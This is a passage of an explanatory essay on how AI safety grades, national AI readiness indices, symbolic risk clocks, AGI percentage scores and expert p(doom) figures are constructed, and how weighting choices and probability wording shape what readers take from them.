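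The Stanford team still had to select the 100 questions, and critics soon attacked the selection. EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, argued that some questions had little to do with transparency and suited companies that sell a product better than groups that give a model away. The Stanford team had let developers contest their scores before publication. This protects well against wrong answers, but it doesn't help a developer who thinks a question is unfair.

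In the December 2025 edition, the average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100. The team had changed the questions and added companies since the previous edition, so the drop partly reflects those changes. Finding out how much transparency declined would require comparing the same companies on the questions that both editions share.

A newer index rates models instead of companies but has almost the same name as the institute's, so writers now have to say which one they mean. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the newer index on 1 December. It combines four public tests with one of the firm's own, and measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Others can rerun the public tests, which makes the index much closer to a measurement than a panel's grade, although somebody still had to decide which requests are harmful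 and which tests to combine. It also covers a much smaller part of safety than the institute's index does. A model could score well even if its developer had no plan for a serious accident.

### What the index brings to light

The Future of Life Institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure" on companies to meet higher standards. A grade suits that purpose because it is easy to understand and can embarrass a company. The pressure may be working. In the winter edition, the institute noted that Anthropic had promised to publish its whistleblower policy, and by the summer Anthropic had published its policy for reporting breaches of its safety framework. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. Tegmark has an interest in saying so, and new laws in California and elsewhere push companies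 in the same direction, so nobody can tell how much of the change is due to the index.

Participation has not grown lately. Five of eight companies answered the winter survey and five of nine answered the summer one. Meta joined and xAI dropped out. Meta then rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Answering the survey counts as an indicator and gives reviewers more to read, so the changes in participation may have contributed to both shifts in rank. But Meta had also published a more detailed safety framework, and xAI had faced the scandal over Grok's images.

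Readers who want to know about a particular company will learn more from the evidence than from the grade. The evidence fills about 85 pages, most of it with links to the original documents, and the institute prints the companies' survey answers in full. According to its answers, OpenAI had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of a serious incident, although California law now requires such reports. At least some outside testing of its model also finished only after the model had been widely used inside the company for a period. A critic who thinks the reviewers were too harsh or too kind can use the same pages to argue for a different grade.

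## Taking apart a readiness index or a symbolic clock

Governments get scores too. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy that advises governments, publishes a Government AI Readiness Index covering 195 countries. In the latest edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) put the United States first with 88.36 out of 100. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) scores 174 countries from 0 to 1 in its similar AI Preparedness Index. These scores look more like measurements than a company's C+ does, because they come from spreadsheets with dozens of columns. Some of the columns do contain measurements, but people chose which columns to include and how to combine them.

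### From indicators to a rank

To build a composite index, researchers choose indicators, fill gaps in the data, convert everything to a common scale, give each indicator a weight and add up the results. Each step can change who comes first. Take two invented countries with scores out of 100 on three indicators.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 80 | 60 |
| Skilled workers | 50 | 75 |
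| Data laws | 60 | 58 |
| Average with equal weights | 63.3 | 64.3 |
| Average with computing power counted twice | 67.5 | 63.3 |

B is ahead with equal weights, and A is ahead if computing power counts twice. A much smaller change also reverses the order. Equal weights give computing power 33.3% of the total, and the countries tie when it gets about 36.5% and the other two indicators share the rest equally. Above that A leads, and nobody could show that computing power makes up 33% of a country's readiness rather than 37%.

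Estimating missing data can have the same effect. Suppose there are no data on B's laws, so the researchers estimate a score from similar countries. With equal weights, any estimate below 55 puts A ahead.

Rescaling is harder to notice. Raw indicators come in different units, and a common way to convert them is to give the worst country 0 and the best 100:

rescaled score = 100 × (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

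If the lowest computing score in the world is 40 and the highest is 90, rescaling leaves A's score at 80 but lowers B's from 60 to 40. B's average falls to 57.7, which puts A ahead even though the weights are still equal.

How to combine the scores is also a choice. In an ordinary average, a high score in one area makes up for a low score in another. A geometric mean allows less of this. It gives A 62.1 and B 63.9, nearly doubling B's lead over the ordinary average, because A's scores are less even.

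Some researchers try to avoid these decisions. The Blavatnik School of Government uses plain averages throughout its index of public administration and leaves gaps in the data unfilled. But plain averages still produce weights. One theme in that index has eight metrics grouped into three indicators, and since eight doesn't divide evenly by three, some metrics must count for more than others.

### What goes into the two indices

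Oxford Insights sorts 69 indicators into six groups it calls pillars. The previous edition's sources, listed in UCLA's *Data Critique*, show how mixed such inputs are. The Top500 list of supercomputers is an observation that anyone can check. The World Economic Forum's Executive Opinion Survey records business leaders' opinions of their own countries. Oxford Insights' staff also did desk research, partly using the World Bank's GovTech Maturity Index. That index relies on self-reports from 158 governments, and Vasconcelos, Dener and colleagues (2025), in *2025 GTMI brief*, stress that it is "not a ranking".

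Policy capacity, one of the six pillars, appears to be scored from a short checklist, since the United States, Canada, Chile, China and Denmark all get exactly 92.50. Egypt and Serbia get 100, and Switzerland gets 39. Whether a government has published an AI strategy is a matter of fact, but somebody decided that it should count towards a readiness score. Iida and colleagues call their framework "normative", meaning that it reflects what they think governments should attend to.

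A reader can work out the weights from the published scores. AI infrastructure counts for 25%, as does the development and diffusion of AI. Governance and public sector adoption count for 15% each, and policy capacity and resilience for 10% each. These weights reproduce the overall scores of the United States, France, Britain, Canada, Brazil and Chile to within a hundredth of a point.

A low score can reflect a lack of evidence rather than a lack of ability, as it can when reviewers grade secretive companies. China gets 49 for public sector adoption and Bhutan gets 73. Iida and colleagues write that China's position probably understates what it can do, because its government discloses little about how it uses AI. Oxford Insights now invites governments to submit evidence for the next edition. That should fill some gaps, though it will help most where officials have time to respond.

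The IMF's index, first published in 2024, is simpler. It averages four parts: digital infrastructure, skills and labour policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. Years of schooling and internet subscriptions are observed, as far as national statistics allow. The score for how quickly a country's laws adapt to digital business comes from the opinions of executives who answered the World Economic Forum's survey. The IMF's economists chose the four parts and decided to weight them equally.

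### When the method changes and the rank moves

Until 2024, Oxford Insights asked how ready a government was to use AI in public services. For the 2025 edition, it asked how far a government can "harness AI to benefit the public", and it replaced its three pillars with six. The weights changed too, since the previous edition used equal weights, according to UCLA. These changes alone could move a country up or down many places in the ranking.

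AKP's *Cambodia Moves Up Government AI Readiness Index* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the country's telecommunications ministry announced a rise from 145th to 118th and called it "remarkable progress". The first rank was calculated with the index's old method and the second with its new one.

Uzbekistan ranked 87th in 2023, 70th in 2024 and 62nd in 2025. According to UZA's *O‘zbekiston sun’iy intellektda* (2026), officials presented this rise of 25 places to President Shavkat Mirziyoyev in August 2026 as an important result, and the country now aims for the top 50 by 2030. The first 17 places came before the change of method and the last eight came with it. The government had adopted an AI strategy and started more than 30 pilot projects, so some of the rise may well be real. To find out how much, somebody would have to score both years with the same method.

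Economists have taken apart an index outside AI, the World Bank's *Doing Business* ranking. Chile had slid from 34th to 57th, mostly under President Michelle Bachelet, which suited critics who thought her left-leaning government was bad for business. In January 2018 Paul Romer, then the bank's chief economist, apologised to Chile and said the decline came mainly from changes in method. Justin Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa of the Center for Global Development recalculated the ranks with a fixed method and a fixed set of countries, and most of the slide disappeared. An outside audit later found no sign that anyone had manipulated Chile's figures.

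Oxford Insights had changed its method before. Apolitical's *Singapore and UK pull ahead in global AI ranking* attributed much of Denmark's and Spain's movement between the 2017 and 2019 editions to new metrics. *Government AI Readiness Index 2020* (Shearer, Stirling and Pasquarelli, 2020) used 33 indicators, three times as many as the 2019 edition. Each change may have improved the index, but the eight editions cannot be read as a single trend because they did not all measure the same things.

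Ranks can also change because of a mistake. Oxford Insights published incorrect scores in December 2025 and replaced them in January. Cruz (2025), in *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*, had correctly reported the first version, which ranked the Philippines 49th. The corrected table ranks it 43rd, which would be a rise of 13 places, but the text of the corrected report still gives the rise as seven. China's score rose in the correction, from 75.55 to about 76.3, but its rank fell from 6th to 8th because other countries' scores rose more.

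Officials sometimes give an index score a unit it doesn't have. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation's *+14 spots in a year* (2025) lists "99.63%" as a record level of digitalisation of government services. In the corrected table, 99.63 is Estonia's score for public sector adoption, and Ukraine has 80.24. The ministry may have used a figure from the faulty December data or a score for something narrower. Either way, the number is a score out of 100, not the percentage of Ukraine's services that are online.

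A target based on rank also affects what a government will want to do. Uzbekistan's score is about 56.1, and Chile holds 50th place with 59.3. If other countries' scores stayed the same, Uzbekistan could overtake Chile by raising policy capacity from 80.5 to 100 and governance from 79 to 88, without adding a data centre or an engineer. Better policy and governance may be worth having, but the president's advisers could reach the target without making a noticeable difference to Uzbek hospitals or schools.

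### Testing whether a rank holds up

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is the standard guide to building such indices and recommends two related tests. In an uncertainty analysis, researchers recalculate the index many times with other reasonable choices, such as dropping an indicator, filling gaps differently, changing the rescaling, drawing new weights or replacing the average with a geometric mean. This gives each country a range of ranks instead of a single rank. In a sensitivity analysis, they work out how much of that variation comes from each choice, including choices that matter only in combination.

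For countries A and B, a computer could draw the three weights at random, with every possible split equally likely. B would come first in about 51% of the draws and A in 49%, so the three indicators don't show which country is ahead.

The handbook also suggests a summary figure, the average shift in rank. For M countries it is

average shift = (1/M) × Σ |new rank − published rank|

Anyone can try one small part of this on Oxford Insights' corrected table by giving its six pillars equal weights.

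| Country | Published rank | Rank with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 |
| France | 2 | 2 |
| Britain | 3 | 3 |
| China | 8 | 12 |
| Denmark | 11 | 5 |
| Estonia | 21 | 14 |
| Switzerland | 26 | 38 |
| Uzbekistan | 62 | 64 |

Among the published top twelve, the average shift is 1.7 places. The first three keep their positions, and Uzbekistan hardly moves. Switzerland drops 12 places because its low score for policy capacity now counts for a sixth of the total instead of a tenth. Swiss and Danish ministers would have good reason to ask about the weights. A full test would also vary the 69 indicators and the treatment of gaps, and would almost certainly produce wider ranges.

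### What it means when indices agree

Another check is to compare an index with similar ones. Puerta Pereira (2025), in *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, covers nine. Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, compared five and found an average correlation of 0.47 between pairs. Adding two newer indices on governance and responsible AI brought the average down to 0.33. India's best and worst ranks are 61 places apart, and those of the United States are four apart.

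Much of this disagreement is harmless, since an index of start-ups and an index of human rights ought to differ. The disagreement between measures of innovation and research is more worrying, because they are meant to describe much the same thing, yet their average correlation across six of the indices was only 0.58. Levy Yeyati acknowledges that differences in the countries covered and in the years of the data partly explain this.

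The Oxford Insights and IMF indices, by contrast, have a correlation of 0.93, but they are not independent checks on each other. Both score countries higher for effective government and good digital networks, and both have drawn on the World Economic Forum's survey of executives. If those executives rate their own country too generously, both scores will be too high.

Levy Yeyati also worries that governments "invest for the index", for example by publishing glossy strategies. His working paper says that "perverse incentives are real". *Are We Ready for AI?* (2026), the peer-reviewed version published by the Inter-American Development Bank, says more cautiously that flaws in the indices "might incentivize" such behaviour. It proposes another scorecard as a remedy, adapted to Latin America, but somebody will have to choose the indicators for that one too.

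### Eighty-five seconds to midnight

People set the Doomsday Clock by judgement, not calculation. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that veterans of the American atomic bomb project founded in 1945, put the clock on its cover in 1947. The artist Martyl Langsdorf set it at seven minutes to midnight because that looked good on the page. The magazine's editor later moved the hands according to his own view of world events. Since his death in 1973, the Bulletin's Science and Security Board has chosen the setting after consulting a board of sponsors that includes Nobel laureates.

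In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' board moved the Doomsday Clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. AI was one of the reasons, alongside nuclear weapons, climate change and biological threats. The board worries about the use of AI in military decisions, in spreading false information and in designing dangerous organisms. But it sets one time for all these threats, so nobody can tell from the clock how much AI contributed. A writer who cites the clock as evidence about AI risk is also citing the board's opinions about the other threats.

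The Bulletin's board began counting in seconds in 2020, when it moved the Doomsday Clock from two minutes to 100 seconds to midnight. Few minutes were left, and the board wanted to convey urgency. Seconds also make the setting sound more exact, although the board had no more precise way to judge the risk than before. In 1963, after a treaty banning most nuclear tests, the clock went back five minutes. In 2025 it went forward one second, and the Bulletin said that even a single second should be taken as a sign of extreme danger. The size of a step has no fixed meaning, so nobody can conclude that the risk changed 300 times as much in 1963 as in 2025.

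The Bulletin denies that the clock is a forecast and compares the board to a doctor who makes a diagnosis from symptoms and test results. The clock stayed at seven minutes throughout the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 because the crisis ended before anyone had time to reset it. Anyone who read the clock as a gauge of danger would have to conclude that the danger did not rise during those weeks.

The Doomsday Clock is arbitrary, but it is probably harder to mistake for a measurement than a readiness score is. Everyone knows that its midnight is symbolic, and news reports nearly always name the scientists who moved the hands. A readiness score of 88.36 has nothing comparable to show readers that it records a judgement.

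### A clock with a dashboard

IMD, a business school in Lausanne, launched an AI Safety Clock in September 2024. Midnight represents the arrival of uncontrolled artificial general intelligence. The clock started at 29 minutes to midnight and stood at 20 a year later.

IMD describes its inputs in more detail than the Bulletin does. Its team tracks how sophisticated AI systems are, how far they act on their own and how much they can do in the physical world, and weighs these against progress in regulation. A dashboard collects material from more than 1,000 websites and over 3,000 news feeds. The team combines these data with expert judgement to choose a time. IMD's description includes no formula for that step, so a second team with the same news feeds could not work out whether the clock should show 20 minutes or 35.

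The volume of data therefore supports the setting less than it seems to. In *Time*, Michael Wade, who leads the project, described the first setting as a measure of how close we are to a tipping point. Readers who believe that may treat the minutes as equal steps. Because the clock moved nine minutes in its first year, they could then project that it would reach midnight around the end of 2027, a forecast IMD never made. A reading of 20 minutes also doesn't mean that AI is less urgent than the dangers behind the Bulletin's 85 seconds, because the two clocks count down to different events and neither has a real unit of measurement.

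### Fifty-seven per cent of a general intelligence

The last example starts from test results, which are much closer to measurements. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and many co-authors, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult at mental tasks. It bases its list of what such an adult can do on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. The paper derives ten abilities from this theory, gives each a maximum of 10%, and scores two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

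| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Hendrycks and his co-authors write that such totals "concretely quantify" both fast progress and the gap that remains. People soon repeated the result as a distance, saying that GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI. That would follow only if progress towards AGI ran along a single scale and every percentage point were an equal amount of it. The last few points might take a month, or they might be the hardest part of the problem.

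Critics objected to the equal weights, for which psychology offers no basis. GPT-5's total would be 52% if memory storage counted twice, and 66% if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each counted twice. Both models would get zero with a geometric mean, because a zero for any one ability makes the total zero. Others doubted that a theory of how abilities vary among people suits machines, which can do very well at one task and badly at a similar one. The scoring also leaves room for discretion, because the paper describes kinds of task without tying them all to one fixed test.

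The paper anticipates part of this criticism. It uses equal weights to favour breadth and accepts that other weights are possible. It also warns that a total can hide a crippling weakness, since a system with 90% overall and zero for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia. It leaves out physical skills on purpose, because its definition covers only mental ones. These replies are reasonable, but they are better arguments for publishing the ten scores than the total.

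The comparison between the models is much more reliable than either percentage. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. Countries A and B, by contrast, changed places after a small adjustment. A writer with room for only one sentence could report that GPT-5 equalled or beat GPT-4 on every ability, and that neither could store new long-term memories.

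## Choosing between a number, a range and words

A writer who says that GPT-5 equalled or beat GPT-4 on every ability, instead of giving the two percentages, loses little information. Probabilities are harder to put into words. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the plan had about a 30% chance of success, but they wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy took this to mean that the odds were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) use the episode to argue for numbers in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. Sherman Kent also argued for numbers, after the misunderstanding over Yugoslavia.

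Many officials resist numbers because they fear that a percentage makes an opinion look more scientific than it is. A range might be a compromise, but some experts worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. Researchers have tested these fears in experiments about prices, unemployment, military raids and the climate, but people have far more evidence about any of those subjects than about extinction by AI.

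### Precise figures and confident speakers

Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer tested whether a precise figure makes its source seem more confident. In their first study, volunteers compared people who had answered questions with figures such as "2,611 miles" or "2,600 miles", and judged those who gave more significant digits to be more confident. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* reports that in the second study, 163 paid participants guessed the prices of items after hearing suggestions such as $60 or $63 from an audience. They then chose which audience members would advise them in later rounds. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* reports that participants clearly preferred the more precise advisers. In a later experiment with 195 people, more precise advice also tended to have more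 influence, and very precise advice did not backfire.

Precision is often a good reason to trust an estimate, but not an estimate of the chance of extinction. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people who gave more significant figures in their estimates tended to be both more confident and more accurate. Someone who gives a distance as 2,611 miles may well have looked it up. Nobody can look up the chance of extinction, and the second decimal in the superforecasters' 0.38% may come only from taking the midpoint of two rounder answers.

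Zhang and Schwarz (2013) report that precision stops influencing people once they doubt the speaker's expertise or honesty. A reader who distrusts AI companies might therefore dismiss "11.3%" from an employee as easily as "about 10%", while one who trusts them would take the decimal as a sign of careful work.

### Numbers compared with words

In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested whether stating a probability as a number creates an illusion of rigour. They recruited 407 national security officials, most of them senior American military officers, and 3,017 people online.

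In the first experiment, participants read about proposed operations such as a hostage rescue. They were randomly assigned to see the chances either in words, such as "likely", or as percentages, such as 65%. They then rated their support for going ahead and their support for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale.

People who saw numbers were more cautious about acting than people who saw words, the opposite of what we would expect if numbers created an illusion of rigour. Among 1,458 online participants, average support for acting was 0.45 points lower with numbers. Among 199 officials who judged only the hostage rescue, support for acting averaged 4.52 with numbers and 5.33 with words, while support for waiting averaged 4.11 and 3.14 respectively. Among the other 208 officials, support for acting differed by only 0.10 points, which could be chance.

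This is reassuring, but it may not hold for AI figures. Both versions of the hostage story included a warning that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information. Headlines about p(doom) seldom include such a warning, and a percentage without one might mislead people more.

Some of the extra caution in the group given numbers may also have been a response to worse odds. That group read that there was a 35% chance of harm to civilians, while the other read that harm was "unlikely". According to a review that Friedman and colleagues cite, people typically take "unlikely" to mean about 16%.

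The experiment is also consistent with the finding that people prefer precise advisers, because Jerez-Fernandez and colleagues compared a precise number with a round one, whereas Friedman and colleagues compared numbers with words. People could find "10%" no more rigorous than "unlikely" but less rigorous than "11.3%".

The second experiment tested people who make estimates. Participants judged how likely 35 statements about world affairs were to be true, using either percentages or seven set phrases. Friedman and colleagues converted both kinds of answer to the same coarse scale and scored them. Officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than officials who used phrases, and the gap was 11% for online participants.

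Overconfidence made the officials less accurate when they used percentages. Their estimates were 26 points away from 50% on average with percentages and 19 points away with phrases. The weakest estimators accounted for most of the loss in accuracy. Among the better half of participants, the format made no reliable difference to accuracy.

Training may help people make better estimates. In a study of 1,894 national security officials, Friedman (2025) found that two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence (*The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*). But no one can check whether such training improves estimates of extinction risk.

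### What rounding costs

Friedman, Baker and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when they become vaguer. They used 888,328 forecasts from 1,832 people, made between 2011 and 2015 for the Good Judgment Project, the research project that identified the first superforecasters. The 380 questions covered events such as elections and nuclear tests. The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 100% into equal steps, moved each forecast to the middle of its step, and scored it again. The table shows how much worse the average Brier score became.

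| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| seven steps, like a typical list of phrases | 1.9% | 40% |
| three steps, like low, medium and high | 12% | 236% |
| two steps, likely or unlikely | 31% | 562% |

Superforecasters lose the most because they often give very low or very high probabilities and are usually right. If one of them gives 1% to an event that doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.0001. Using three steps changes the 1% to 16.7% and worsens the score to 0.028. A few questions with very large losses raise the averages, but even on the median question the superforecasters' scores got 10%, 55% and 142% worse.

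These results don't necessarily contradict the experiment in which officials did worse with percentages, because everyone in the Good Judgment Project gave percentages and the researchers rounded them afterwards. We don't know how well the same people would have done with phrases. The forecasters were also volunteers who had made at least 25 forecasts in a year, and some had an hour of training. Together, the studies suggest that practised forecasters can put useful detail into a number, and that unpractised people may add only overconfidence.

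Rounding to seven steps would hide most of the disagreement about AI. The lowest step runs from 0 to 14%, so the superforecasters' 0.38%, the AI experts' 3% and Carlsmith's 5% would all become the same phrase. It is unknown whether rounding would also make these estimates less accurate, because forecasters in the project made their predictions an average of only 76 days before the question closed.

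Forecasters had trouble with small probabilities even over such short periods. When Friedman and colleagues rounded all forecasts below about 14% to the middle of that range, accuracy fell on average but rose slightly on the median question. The study doesn't support printing decimals either. Three-quarters of the forecasts were multiples of five percentage points. The average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 steps, each about nine points wide, although dividing the scale into equal steps is a poor way to test whether anyone can tell 0.1% from 1%.

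### How readers take "likely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, gives its likelihood phrases fixed probability ranges. Verma, Howgego and Padma list "very likely" as more than 90%, "likely" as more than 66%, "unlikely" as less than 33%, "very unlikely" as less than 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" as less than 1%.

David Budescu and colleagues tested whether readers understand four of these phrases as the IPCC intends. They collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages (Budescu, 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and gave the percentage they thought each one meant. In all 25 samples, their answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely".

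Some participants had the IPCC's table of definitions, as readers of its reports do. Others saw the range in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The second group's answers matched the IPCC's meanings better and varied less from person to person. Definitions work best next to the words they define, and few readers will turn to an appendix to find them.

Better definitions also help, but only partly. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) built new ranges from what people mean by probability phrases in daily life. They based the ranges on American answers and tested them on Australian and British ones. About 40% of the answers matched the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Most answers still fell outside the new ranges, which is hard to avoid when, as Juanchich (2020)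 notes, some people think "unlikely" means 5% and others 50%.

In the IPCC's terms, the AI researchers' median estimate of 5% for extinction would be "very unlikely". If readers take that phrase to mean a probability closer to 50%, as they do in climate reports, many will think the researchers gave a much higher figure. Hubinger's "more than 10%" has no equivalent phrase, because it sets no upper limit.

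Words can also carry advice. A person who thinks the risk is 5% could say "it is unlikely that AI will kill us", which suggests that the reader can relax, or "there is a real chance that AI will kill us", which suggests that the reader should act. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* reports that words convey an implied recommendation better than they convey a probability, while the reverse is true of numbers. It recommends that experts give forecasts as numbers and advice as reasoned arguments.

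*Numbers Tell, Words Sell* presents evidence that experts tend to choose numbers when they want to tell the truth and words when they want to persuade. In the debate on AI, however, a number can also persuade, because a 10% chance of extinction is alarming whether or not anyone can justify the figure.

### Ranges and trust

The largest experiments on ranges come from the University of Cambridge. For *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues ran four online experiments in which 4,249 participants read short texts about topics such as unemployment and migration. Some texts gave only a figure, while others added a range or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

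The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, and the sentence lowered it by 0.55. The sentence also lowered trust in the people behind the number by 0.21, while the range had no detectable effect on that trust. The researchers also tested the range on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Readers who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure less certain than those who saw only 3.9%, but trusted it about as much.

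Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, got similar results with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of people in their seventies who catch COVID-19 need hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a general statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. In a second study with 2,309 people in Britain, some participants read a forecast of daily deaths for the coming week, with or without a range. The range did not reliably change their trust in the forecast or its source.

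However, Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists in general. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) describe the literature as mixed on whether people follow advice more or less when it includes a range.

Van der Bles and colleagues also found that calling a figure "estimated" did not make people think it less certain, so a writer who reports "an estimated 10% risk" still needs to say whose opinion it is. When the researchers halved or doubled the range around an unemployment figure, people's sense of how uncertain it was hardly changed. Readers might therefore see little difference between "5% (4% to 6%)" and "5% (0.1% to 40%)" unless the writer adds that the second range is very wide.

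A range for unemployment has an agreed meaning, because statisticians calculate it from the size of the survey. Ranges for AI risk can mean several things. Hinton's 10–20% is his rough impression. Carlsmith's 0.1% to 40% came from using low and high values for his premises. A panel's range shows how much its members disagree, and it could be narrow because they all made the same mistake. Readers can't tell which kind of range they are seeing unless the writer tells them.

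### Belief and Plausibility

A range around a probability still doesn't separate evidence from ignorance. To separate them, *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends that experts report Belief and Plausibility as well as probability. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence that it won't. On CSET's die with three unseen faces, which comes from this paper, the one visible star gives a Belief of 1/6, the two visible blanks give a Plausibility of 4/6, and the three visible faces together suggest a probability of 1/3.

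Lohn writes such a state of knowledge as three numbers that add up to one, [C, N, I]. C is certainty that the event will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The other quantities follow from them:

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

probability = C / (C + N)

The table applies these formulas to the die and to two imaginary experts on AI catastrophe.

| | [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
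|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die | [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 17% | 67% | 33% |
| Expert with no ignorance | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert with almost no evidence | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

Both experts would say 25% if asked for their p(doom), since 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75) and 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.003) both equal 0.25. But a government should treat their answers differently. The first expert thinks the evidence is complete, so there is nothing left to study. The second has hardly any evidence either way, so even modest research could change the answer a lot.

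Lohn also applies this to the sceptics and the concerned group that the Forecasting Research Institute brought together in 2023, using probabilities of 0.1% for the sceptics and 25% for the concerned group. The sceptics could hold [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then have the same Belief, 0.05%, although their probabilities differ by a factor of 250. They would agree on how strong the case for catastrophe is and disagree only about the case against it. This is only a possibility, because nobody asked the participants for these numbers. Based on the groups' arguments, Lohn thinks it more likely that their Beliefs differed too.

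When ignorance is high, a small change in the evidence or a different formula can change the probability a lot. If the second expert finds a little more evidence against catastrophe and raises N from 0.003 to 0.009, the probability drops from 25% to 10%. Another reasonable formula, which splits the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, would give about 50% with the original numbers.

An analyst also can't recover all three numbers from a published p(doom). If someone says 20%, the remaining 80% could be ignorance, [0.2, 0, 0.8], or certainty that nothing will happen, [0.2, 0.8, 0]. An analyst who fills in the other two numbers without asking the speaker is making them up.

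### When the combination rules disagree

Lohn's main caveat is that different ways of combining experts' judgements can give very different answers. He takes one expert who is 15% certain of catastrophe and another who is 20% certain. The table shows four results. The last row is a recalculation for the same two experts using a third method from his brief.

| The remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
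|---|---|---|---|
| ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
| certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |
| certainty of no catastrophe | logarithmic pooling | 17% | 17% |

Dempster's and Yager's rules start the same way. Suppose each expert puts the remaining weight on no catastrophe. Their agreement then has a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 for catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 for no catastrophe. The other 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which raises Plausibility to 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32. Dempster's rule drops the conflict and rescales the rest, so Belief becomes 0.03 / 0.71, or 4.2%.

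That 4.2% is lower than either expert's own figure because Dempster's rule assumes each expert has separate evidence that no catastrophe is coming, which makes the combined evidence stronger than either expert's alone. But AI experts have mostly read the same papers. For people who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which here is the same as the geometric mean of odds and gives about 17%.

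He calls the disagreement between methods an important shortcoming, and says that no method is always best. He admits that Belief and Plausibility are as much a matter of opinion as probability. People have had less practice with them, so the numbers could be less accurate, but it may be easier to judge how good the evidence is than to judge what will happen. He wants policymakers to be just as sceptical of the new numbers as of the old ones.

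Plausibility could also be easier to misuse than p(doom). It is high whenever there is little evidence against something, so a far-fetched danger that nobody has studied would score close to 100%. Lohn expects some "alarmingly large" figures and thinks they might lead to stronger policies. A headline saying that scientists find AI catastrophe "99.7% plausible" would be accurate by his definition, but nearly every reader would misunderstand it.

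Besides the probability of a catastrophe, Lohn wants policymakers to ask experts how strong the evidence is for and against it. Asking about the evidence is the most useful part of the proposal, and it needs no formulas. An expert can answer in a few sentences, which are harder to mistake for a measurement than three decimals in brackets.

### Which form suits which purpose

Forecasters who want others to compare or score their judgements should give a number and keep a record of the exact figure they first gave. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and superforecasters gave 70%. If LEAP had recorded only "likely", nobody could later tell which forecast was better. In print, a writer can round a little, such as from 0.38% to "about 0.4%", as long as forecasters who disagree don't end up with the same number.

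For general readers, a phrase with the number beside it works better than the phrase alone. If a sentence reads "The median AI researcher in the survey thought this outcome very unlikely (5%)", a reader who thought "very unlikely" meant 20% can correct the mistake. The writer chose the phrase, so it should not appear in quotation marks as if the researchers had used it.

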